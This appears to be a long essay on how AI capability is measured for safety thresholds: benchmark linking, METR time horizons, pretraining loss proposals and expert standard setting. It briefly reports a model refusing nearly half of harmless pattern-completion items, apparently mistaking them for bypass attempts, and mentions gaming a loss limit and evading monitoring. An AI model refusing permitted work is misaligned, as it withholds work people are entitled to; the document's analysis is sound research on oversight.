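Suppose a test has 50 questions about obscure facts, with a difficulty of 0, and 50 that require multiplying very large numbers, with a difficulty of 3. These difficulties come from older models that answered straight away. A new model has an ability of 1 on the facts, so it gets 73% of them right, but it can use a calculator, so it gets every multiplication right. Its total score is 87%, which corresponds to an ability of 4.1 under the Rasch model.

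Now suppose the test had 90 fact questions and 10 multiplications. The same model would score 76%, which corresponds to an ability of 1.5. The mix of items shouldn't matter this much, but it does because multiplication used to be harder than recall and is now easier, so no single set of difficulties fits both generations. A model that reasons step by step would change the order of difficulty in a similar way, and web search would make the fact questions easy too.

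A possible real case comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all of METR's tasks but only about 7 hours on the private ones. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the result by 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, which would have been an obvious explanation. Almost all of the difference came from a few AI research tasks in which a model tries to optimise something. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at one of these tasks, which the previous version, Opus 4.5, had never completed. METR noted that Opus 4.6 seems to do particularly well on optimisation in general. If so, these tasks became easier for it than other tasks that take people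 equally long. But METR suspects that the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can sway a noisy estimate.

Evaluators need models' answers to individual questions to tell whether an item's relative difficulty has changed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing them, partly so that others can check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or its scores reflect formatting quirks and contamination. Epoch AI could run a rougher check with only the total scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It could estimate each benchmark's difficulty separately from old and new models' scores, then look for benchmarks whose difficulty changed relative to the rest.

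### How linking errors build up

Suppose four links connect five generations of models, and each link has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the score difference between the first and last generations is √(4 × 1.5²) = 3 points. The 95% interval then extends about 6 points in each direction, or about five months of progress at the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year.

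Errors with a common cause are worse because they add up directly. If developers train a little harder for popular tests with each generation, and this makes every link 1.5 points too high, the total error after four links is 6 points, which the standard errors would not reflect.

Evaluators can shorten the chain by running old models on new tests. Truong and colleagues say evaluators rarely do this, but give an example of what they can learn from it. On one safety benchmark, the estimated ability of successive GPT-3.5 versions rose from −0.63 to 0.99 between January and June 2023, then fell to 0.02 in November. Old models may also become unavailable. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

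### Why old scores move

Test results from new models can change an old model's score. Suppose model X has taken two benchmarks that count equally. One puts X at 148 and the other at 150, so X's score is 149. Later, new models take the second benchmark, and their results raise its estimated difficulty by 3 points. The second benchmark now puts X at 153, and X's score rises to 150.5. If the threshold is 150, X has now crossed it, even though the model is the same.

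The same can happen on the ECI, and its inputs change often. According to Stewart, one update in July 2026 added seven benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59.

Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but other models' scores can still change. A model at 166 is 36 points above the lower anchor, which is 1.8 times the distance between the anchors. If new data lead Epoch AI to revise its estimate of that distance by the equivalent of one point, the model's score changes by about 1.8 points. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the institute may also revisit the anchors.

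METR's scale looks more stable because its unit, human working time, has a meaning outside the test. But its scores changed considerably in January 2026, when METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to new testing software (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
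| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If a developer had set a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have been below it on the old version and above it on the new one. The update also shortened the horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, though the two trends used slightly different sets of models. METR attributes the change mainly to the new tasks, which probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty. In early March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% without any new data.

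Better data and corrected mistakes are good reasons to update a scale. But if the scale changes and the threshold stays fixed, the threshold can become stricter or looser without anyone intending it. A developer can avoid this by freezing the scale, or by publishing a conversion with every new version and adjusting the threshold to match.

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) tested a method, already used in school exams, for keeping the scale fixed. The researchers estimate the properties of a set of anchor items once and never change those estimates. When they add a new benchmark, they run a group of reference models on it and estimate only the new items' properties. With 100 anchor items per benchmark, the method predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points, about as accurately as refitting everything. The error did not grow as they added more benchmarks.

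That is encouraging, but the experiment simulated the passage of time by adding existing benchmarks in random order and did not include a new generation of models that solves problems differently. A frozen scale can also preserve errors in the original estimates indefinitely, so those estimates have to be good.

### Are there enough models to estimate the scale?

Jiang and colleagues examined how AI data differ from the data IRT software was built for. AI data have fewer test takers, and their abilities are distributed differently. Students' abilities often roughly follow a bell curve, whereas the distribution for AI models may be lopsided or have several clusters. Clusters are to be expected when developers release models in families and a new training method improves many models at once.

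The researchers took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial answers under three common IRT models. They therefore knew the true values and could check the estimates against them. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they compared four estimation methods:

- Marginal maximum likelihood looks for the item properties that make the answers most probable, averaged over an assumed distribution of abilities, which is usually a bell curve.
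- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values, as Epoch AI's current method does.
- Variational inference saves time by replacing the exact range of plausible values with a simpler approximation.
- A pseudo-Siamese neural estimator uses a pair of neural networks, one for the AI models and one for the items.

They judged each method on whether it could finish the calculation and how well it recovered the models' ranking, their predicted performance and the items' properties. Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled to large benchmarks could give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. A developer with thousands of items and a handful of leading models could face both problems.

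Small samples of models can make an item's estimated properties unstable. Suppose twelve models take an item, and the six strongest get it right while the six weakest get it wrong. The best-fitting discrimination is infinite, because a vertical step fits these answers perfectly. If the strongest model had answered incorrectly, the estimate would have been finite. Real studies use samples this small. For example, *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a neural estimator to estimate four properties for each of 41,871 items from the answers of 12 models.

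Other researchers are more optimistic. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that 12 models chosen to cover the whole range of ability were enough for stable difficulty estimates. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) describes a method for multiple-choice tests that also takes into account which wrong option a model picked, and gets useful estimates from only five models. Habba and colleagues needed about 100 reference models on one set of benchmarks, but only 25 on another.

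These results are compatible with Jiang and colleagues' findings if the models' spread in ability matters as much as their number. That is a serious limitation for a threshold, because a developer wants to place it above current models, where there are no reference models to choose from.

### An audit of the public record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but found that the public data could not support the forecast without strong assumptions. Costa instead audited the data for 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to August 12, 2026.

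Forecasters often try to predict capability from training compute, but only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight models had compute estimates, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 had a horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed model released in 2026. The gaps depend on what developers decide to disclose, so forecasters can't treat them as random.

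Costa also examined how well scores from successive versions of a test can be linked. If a new version only shifts every score by the same amount, a line relating new scores to old ones has a slope of 1. For the seven systems in both versions of METR's time horizon, the slope was 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A 16-fold increase in time horizon on the old version would therefore correspond to a 28-fold increase on the new one. A published conversion would have to stretch the scale as well as shift it, and the amount of stretching is very uncertain with only seven systems.

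The result can also depend on the units. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 when scores were expressed as log-odds, as in IRT, but 1.312 when they were expressed as percentages. With so few systems, the comparisons could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

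The evidence also came from few sources, and METR alone produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). Any bias in METR's tasks or methods may affect all 52, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Costa chose the 62 systems for the purpose, so the percentages don't describe all AI models. The audit also excludes private data, and a developer that keeps its old models can run any test on them. The findings are therefore a bigger problem for outside forecasters than for developers. But outsiders who want to check a developer's claim about a threshold depend on the public record. Costa suggests, among other things, that evaluators run a fixed panel of open-weight models on every new version of a test. This would help outsiders because developers can't withdraw such models once people have copies.

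### What counts as one test taker?

A student sits an exam alone, but an AI model takes a test with a scaffold, a setting for how long it reasons, and a limit on how much computation it can use. Stanford AIMS Lab, a group that studies AI measurement, notes that performance on multi-step tasks depends on the scaffold as much as on the model. Costa's description of a test result can be simplified to

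score = h(θ; protocol, budget, judge) + error

where θ is the model's ability, the protocol includes the prompt and scaffold, and the judge is whoever or whatever grades the answers. A trend in scores is a trend in θ only if the rest stay the same or someone corrects for them.

Computation budgets can change how fast models appear to improve. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested models on hacking tasks with different limits on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizons from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Older models gained less, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A time horizon that seems to double every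 five months at the low limit would double about every three months at the high one.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. More capable models attempt longer tasks, so the limit understates their ability more. Raising the limit also helps more in some subjects than in others. AISI found that scores on programming and mathematics kept rising with the limit, while scores on HealthBench, a medical test, levelled off. The relative difficulty of two benchmarks can therefore depend on the token limit.

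Test set-up affects scores even on simple multiple-choice tests. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models on the same 3,679 questions in 26 reasonable ways, varying the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. Google's gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that range equals 29 index points, or two years of progress at the ECI's recent pace. Four models came first under at least one set-up, though two of them did so only once, by margins of one and three questions.

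Parupudi also found that the most discriminating items were slightly more sensitive to the set-up than others, which is awkward for adaptive tests because they favour such items. But changing the set-up mostly lowered scores. Under the most ordinary set-up, gemma4-31b scored 88%, close to its best result, and no model's best score was more than about six points above its ordinary one. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by trying several set-ups and keeping the best result, as they should when testing for dangerous capabilities.

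The right definition of the test taker depends on whether the score is used for a threshold or a trend. For a weapons threshold, a developer should test the model with the best scaffold and largest budget that a plausible attacker could afford, and specify both in the threshold. As computation gets cheaper, the same money buys more tokens, so a released model may cross the threshold later without a change to its weights. To measure the pace of progress, evaluators need to hold the set-up constant, as CAISI does by fixing the scaffold and token budget. But a single fixed budget understates the newest models' ability, so AISI recommends testing at several budgets and reporting the whole curve of performance against budget.

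### Do many benchmarks average out the errors?

Defenders of a common scale can reply that if one of 59 benchmarks becomes easier for new models, the other 58 keep the error small. METR's results give this some support. After METR changed its tasks and software, the new horizon estimate fell within the old 95% interval for six of the seven models in its comparison that had both old and new estimates. METR also tried several reasonable statistical models and found that most results stayed within the intervals.

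Those intervals are wide, however. GPT-5's old interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so its horizon could have doubled and still fallen within it. The old and new versions also share most of their tasks, which makes agreement between them less surprising.

Averaging works well only if the errors are independent. Suppose each benchmark's difficulty typically shifts by 10 points in either direction for a new generation. If the shifts are unrelated, the average over 25 equally important benchmarks has a typical error of 2 points. If the shifts have a correlation of 0.3, the error is 5.7 points, and using 100 benchmarks reduces it only to 5.5.

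A shared cause is likely when a whole generation of models learns to reason step by step, because that helps with mathematics, programming and science puzzles at once. Saturation also leaves fewer than 59 benchmarks that are very informative about the newest models. The defenders' reply is therefore convincing for comparing two models released in the same season, which probably share most of these shifts, but weaker for a threshold that has to hold for several generations.

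Ho and colleagues found that dropping benchmarks at random hardly changed the rate of progress on their scale, but this kind of check can't reveal a shift that most of the remaining benchmarks share. A harder test would be to remove every mathematics and programming benchmark at once and see whether new models keep their lead over old ones. METR similarly leaves out whole families of related tasks when it compares statistical models, because leaving similar tasks in the data would make the predictions look better than they are.

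## Are the units equal, and would pretraining loss do better?

Even if a score kept its meaning across model generations, a ten-point gain near the top of the scale might not be worth as much as one lower down. How much this matters depends on what developers want to use the scores for.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the winner finished a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured, as in Celsius, where going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 70 to 80. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes multiples meaningful. Ten metres is twice as long as five, but 10°C isn't twice as hot as 5°C, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published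 these distinctions in 1946.

An ordinal scale is enough to tell whether a model is above or below a fixed point, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research needs an interval scale because it depends on whether progress has doubled in speed.

### How a doubling can disappear

Suppose the best model's score rises over four years like this:

| Year | Score | Gain | Rescaled score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
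| 1 | 130 | | 130 | |
| 2 | 140 | 10 | 140 | 10 |
| 3 | 150 | 10 | 150 | 10 |
| 4 | 170 | 20 | 160 | 10 |

On the original scale, the pace of progress doubles in the last year. Halving every distance above 150 removes the doubling but doesn't change the order of the models. A threshold therefore still separates the same models, as long as the developer rescales it too.

We can't tell from benchmark results which version is right. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1. The ECI's equation predicts that the model at 150 scores 27% and the model at 170 scores 73%. On the new scale, the second model is at 160 and the benchmark's difficulty is 155. If we redraw the benchmark's response curve so that it climbs twice as fast above 150, it still predicts 27% and 73%. If we do the same for every benchmark, the two versions make identical predictions for every model. The only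 objection to the new curves is that they have a kink, whereas IRT assumes a smooth S-curve.

A kink looks contrived, but some alternatives are as simple as the original. The Rasch model can also be written as

P = A / (A + B)

where A is exp(θ) and B is exp(b). If a model's ability θ goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 in successive years, A goes from 1 to 2.7, 7.4 and 20. Progress is steady on the first scale and exponential on the second. The slope ratio, which divides the recent rate of growth by the earlier one, would be 1 from year to year on the first and about 2.7 on the second. Both forms are in use for rating chess players.

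Some comparisons of speed only require ranking models by ability. If one developer took 20 months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another took 30, the first was faster over that range however the scale spaces the levels within it. This can't show whether progress at the frontier is accelerating, because no one has covered the newest range before, so there is no earlier time to compare.

### The case against any single axis

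In an August 2026 essay, a critic argued that there is "no good y-axis for AI capability", meaning no axis on which equal distances stand for equal gains. The critic argued in two steps, first from test scores to a latent number, then from that number to what people mean by capability.

In the first step, the S-curve fixes the distances. On every benchmark, it makes a rise from 50% to 73% equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted their scores about as well, and on a straight line the first rise is about 1.5 times as large as the second. If we assume no particular curve, only that better models score higher, the data give us just a ranking. We could instead keep only benchmarks that fit the Rasch model. The steps would then be equal, but they would measure the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly.

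The second step is harder. Sprint times form a ratio scale, and faster footballers tend to be better, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. The critic thinks answering questions is related to capability in a similar way. A higher score is good evidence of more capability, but the difference between two scores may badly distort the difference in capability.

The critic also suspects that part of the acceleration seen in 2024 came from the tests. Researchers design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, and many of those released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. On average, the newer benchmarks in the ECI discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's time horizon joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, which could change the slope of its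 trend in the same way, so the agreement between the two measures may not be independent evidence. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which is a single benchmark and has no such join. The critic doesn't regard this as conclusive, because reasoning models might have brought a real acceleration as well as a new kind of test.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether ability scales have equal units. The psychologist Joel Michell objects that his field assigns numbers to abilities without first testing whether abilities are quantities. We can rank people by ability even if the differences between them have no definite sizes. Rasch's followers reply that the Rasch model offers such a test. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey had proved that if two factors, here ability and difficulty, combine in a suitably additive pattern, both have equal units. Michell replies that the Rasch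 model gets its distances from the randomness in people's answers. Without that randomness, everyone would pass each item below their ability and fail each item above it. The results would then reveal only an order, so a more exact test would, strangely, give less information about distance.

The dispute has practical effects in school testing. When statisticians link exams for different ages to track children's growth, some methods show the differences between children widening with age and others show them narrowing.

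The logistic curve can still be a useful convention if everyone keeps it fixed. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one that agree at two points can disagree in between. Scientists used them anyway, and what they learned led to a better definition of temperature. With a fixed curve, "the slope has doubled" has a definite meaning, and outsiders can check it. We also have some reason to trust the convention, because the ECI's straight line for reasoning models gave the right score for GPT-6 Astra.

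But a convention can't show that danger begins at a slope ratio of 2, since another reasonable scale might put the same change at 1.5 or 3. The convention is also weakest at the top of the scale, where a leading model has few benchmarks at its own level and the assumed shape of the response curve has more influence on its score. Where many benchmarks overlap, a model is always near the middle of some response curve, and the S-curve is nearly straight there.

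### Natural units and their logarithms

Some measures have units that are meaningful in themselves. METR's time horizon is in hours, which have a true zero. It rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If capability is proportional to hours, that one release was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. If each doubling counts equally, it was an advance of 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The second reading seems more sensible, but knowing the unit isn't enough to choose between them.

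Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, goes further and calculates how hard an item is without using anyone's test results. In each item, a model sees the start of a sequence and has to continue it. For example, H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F lists the first letters of the chemical symbols in order. The difficulty is

difficulty = c + log₂ τ

and both parts come from a small language model that serves as a reference.

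1. The reference model reads the visible terms and then a hint, such as "chemical elements". The less probable it finds the hint, the higher the cost c. A hint with a probability of one in a million costs about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million.
2. With the hint, the reference model works out the continuation. The number of tokens it needs is τ. If that is 1,024, it adds 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.
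3. The total is 30 bits. Software tries many hints and keeps the lowest total that leads to the right answer.

The formula comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Finding the rule without a hint would mean trying about 2²⁰ possibilities at about 2¹⁰ steps each, or about 2³⁰ steps, and each extra bit doubles the search. A weak reference model can be used to validate an item that strong models fail, because it has the hint and they don't. The software also rejects a sequence if another rule of similar complexity would continue it differently.

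Out of 151 generated items, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B as the reference. Twelve models tried them, and success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. For the ten models that also had an ECI score, the two measures correlated at 0.76. The hardest item was rated at 380 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest test taker, and its success rate fell below a third at 190 bits. The test therefore has some items, though only a few, that are too hard for current models but still have known difficulties, which ordinary IRT can't supply.

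Hernández-Orallo presents the bits as a ratio scale. Results from three reference models allow a partial check of this. Each model's ability below is the midpoint between the difficulties at which its fitted success rate passes two thirds and one third.

| Reference model | GPT-5.6 Sol (bits) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 160 | 87 | 1.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 152 | 78 | 1.9 |
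| Qwen3-8B | 239 | 121 | 2.0 |

The number of bits depends heavily on the reference model, so anyone setting a threshold in bits would have to specify which one to use. The ratio between the two models varies much less with the reference model, which supports the claim of a ratio scale. The last row is the least reliable. The hardest item that Qwen3-8B could certify was rated at only 190 bits, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 239 is an extrapolation.

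Ability can be measured in search steps or in bits, which are the logarithm of search steps. In bits, GPT-5.6 Sol has almost twice Haiku's ability. In search steps, it has 2⁷³ times Haiku's ability with Qwen3-14B as the reference. Both are ratio scales, but they imply very different rates of improvement.

The test also measures only how well models find patterns in sequences, and the patterns draw mostly on English and Western culture. Refusals affected the results too. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 requests, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified the cryptic sequences as attempts to bypass them. The published results use a version that passes refused requests to another model, which supplied about two fifths of Fable's answers.

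### What pretraining loss measures

AI developers have another measure in bits, or in units that convert to bits. They train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and the result is a base model. In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for solving problems, writing code and behaving as an assistant should. Pretraining loss describes the first stage only:

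loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the base model gives to each actual next token in text it has not seen. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is exp(loss), which is 2 in this example, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pretraining loss avoids several of the problems with benchmarks. It needs no answer key that could contain errors. It keeps falling as models improve, down to an unknown floor set by what is unpredictable in the text. A company can measure it on private documents, which reduces the risk of contamination. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including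 some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed building safety standards on pretraining loss. Companies would accept the same ceilings, set partly by loss, and would stay below each one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

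overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. That expectation is hard to test in advance. In a collection of reactions, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

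### Did pretraining speed up sevenfold?

Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio depends on the unit, though less than the dispute over axes might suggest. If the losses use natural logarithms, converting them to perplexity lowers the ratio to about 6.4 for a loss of 0.90 before the change and 0.80 after it. We could instead count only the loss that a better model could remove. If the text were unpredictable enough that no model could get below 0.6, the ratio would be about 11. All three ratios are far above 2, so OpenAI's pretraining clearly sped up in any of these units.

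The cause is less clear. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model released around March 2026 then combined two years of research. On this account, much of the steep fall comes from OpenAI catching up, and the pace may not last. The data fit this explanation well. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so any recovery looks like an enormous multiple of the earlier rate.

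The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and newer models train on more code, so their loss might fall faster there than on other text. The held-out sample was also small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports that perplexities on code, web text and a third mix of data were strongly correlated across open models. This is some evidence against the first problem, though OpenAI's models could behave differently.

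### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, pretraining loss doesn't capture any of what models gain from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the figures for OpenAI's models.

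| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss doesn't put finished models in the right order, which is a more basic failure than unequal units because a threshold needs at least a correct ranking.

Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on loss would leave untouched. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted

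ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

so that c is the yearly gain among models with equally good base models. It came to 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the 13.3-point pace of the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the result carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at best halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies under a limit would put more effort into the methods it left free. The estimate also treats all ECI points as equal.

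The second drawback is that a company could easily manipulate the measure. A limit on loss would give developers an incentive to make a model look worse, the opposite of the incentive benchmark leaderboards create. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan warns that changes to training could raise a model's loss without making it weaker, at almost no cost. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

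The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards. 凤凰网 reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

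Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). An unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and, as 机器之心 reports, a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Loss and the AECI can therefore improve together when pretraining improves, even though they diverge when reinforcement learning improves.

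### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan wants companies to track loss alongside the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also proposed using loss together with other measurements, so the two differ mainly over how much weight to give loss.

Combining measures helps because they miss different things. Pretraining loss can give warning before reinforcement learning begins, but it misses the gains from that stage. An index such as the AECI includes those gains, but its steps are equal only by convention, and it depends on a supply of hard benchmarks. A test measured in bits can generate hard items without human experts, but it covers a single kind of reasoning. Time horizons are easy to interpret, but they describe the tasks METR chose, which are mostly in software. None of the four would show whether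 a model can judge which weapons project will work.

How a company combines its measures also determines how much their units matter. If it averages them, it has to decide how many index points a 0.01 fall in loss is worth, and no theory provides that number. If it acts whenever any one measure crosses its own limit, each measure only has to put models in the right order.

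## Where on the scale would a threshold go?

Someone has to choose the limit, whichever measure a developer uses. A scale can show that one model is ten points above another, but benchmark results don't show the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Exam boards have the same problem. IRT can place every trainee doctor on a scale of medical knowledge without showing how much a doctor needs to know to treat patients safely. Boards therefore ask experts to choose a cut score, the lowest passing score, in a process psychometricians call standard setting.

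### How exam boards choose a pass mark

The psychologist William Angoff described the Angoff method in 1971. A panel of experts first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each expert then estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right. Suppose the panel's average estimates for five questions are 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%. They add up to 3, so the pass mark is three out of five. With IRT, the board can find the ability at which the expected score is 3 and apply the same standard to next year's questions.

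In the bookmark method, which American test developers introduced in the 1990s, the experts get a booklet of items sorted from easiest to hardest based on real candidates' answers. Each expert places a bookmark where the borderline candidate would no longer have a good chance of success, usually defined as two-thirds. The cut score is the ability that gives a two-thirds chance of success on the marked item.

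Two thirds is a convention, and the choice affects the result. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per index point, a model reaches a two-thirds chance of success 6.9 points above the difficulty and an 80% chance 13.9 points above it. Experts told to use a stricter definition should move their bookmarks to easier items, but they tend not to move them far enough.

Experts also disagree about where to set the cut score. If nine experts' choices have a standard deviation of 6 points, their average has a standard error of 2 points.

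### Who is the borderline candidate?

For a capability threshold, the borderline candidate is an AI model that only just makes the harm possible. Nobody has knowingly encountered such a model for bioweapons, whereas medical examiners have met many borderline doctors. Experts would also struggle to guess which items the model would get right, since even GPQA-Diamond's question writers were poor at predicting which questions are hard for AI models.

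Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is about models that can replace scarce specialists, so the panel could instead estimate how one of those specialists would do on each item and use the total as the cut score. This only works if the items test what makes the specialist valuable. Leading models already outscore experts by a wide margin on the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, so an Angoff panel that used it would set a cut score that models have already passed, even though they can't do the specialists' job.

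Experts make an easier judgment in the bookmark method. They look at a real task and decide whether a model that could do it, and everything easier, would remove the obstacle that stops most attackers. Threat specialists already reason in much this way. But they would need a booklet of tasks relevant to the threat, including some beyond today's models, and IRT can't estimate the difficulty of a task that every model fails. The order of the tasks also has to relate to danger. A bookmark is of little use if an obscure factual question comes after a task in troubleshooting a failed experiment. Experts would also need two booklets for a threat that requires two separate skills.

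Exam boards usually show the panel how many candidates would fail under its provisional cut score, then let it reconsider. A panel setting an AI threshold could check which released models would be above it. If one of them has been public for a year without strong safeguards and no attack has followed, the threshold may be too low. But this is weak evidence, because few people attempt such attacks and a model could raise the risk substantially without causing one in its first year.

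### Difficulty in human hours

Panels would find the job easier if points on the scale meant something to them. Epoch AI itself describes an ECI value as "an abstract number". METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead.
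2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

We can write the curve as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

where t is the task's length, H is the model's horizon and β is the slope. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, except that the difficulty comes from people rather than from AI models' answers. If H is 8 hours and β is 0.7, the model succeeds on 67% of four-hour tasks and 89% of one-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about two hours, so a threshold in hours has to specify a success rate.

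The eight hours in an eight-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes much sooner. That person is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would be slower than an employee who knows it well. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and the model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

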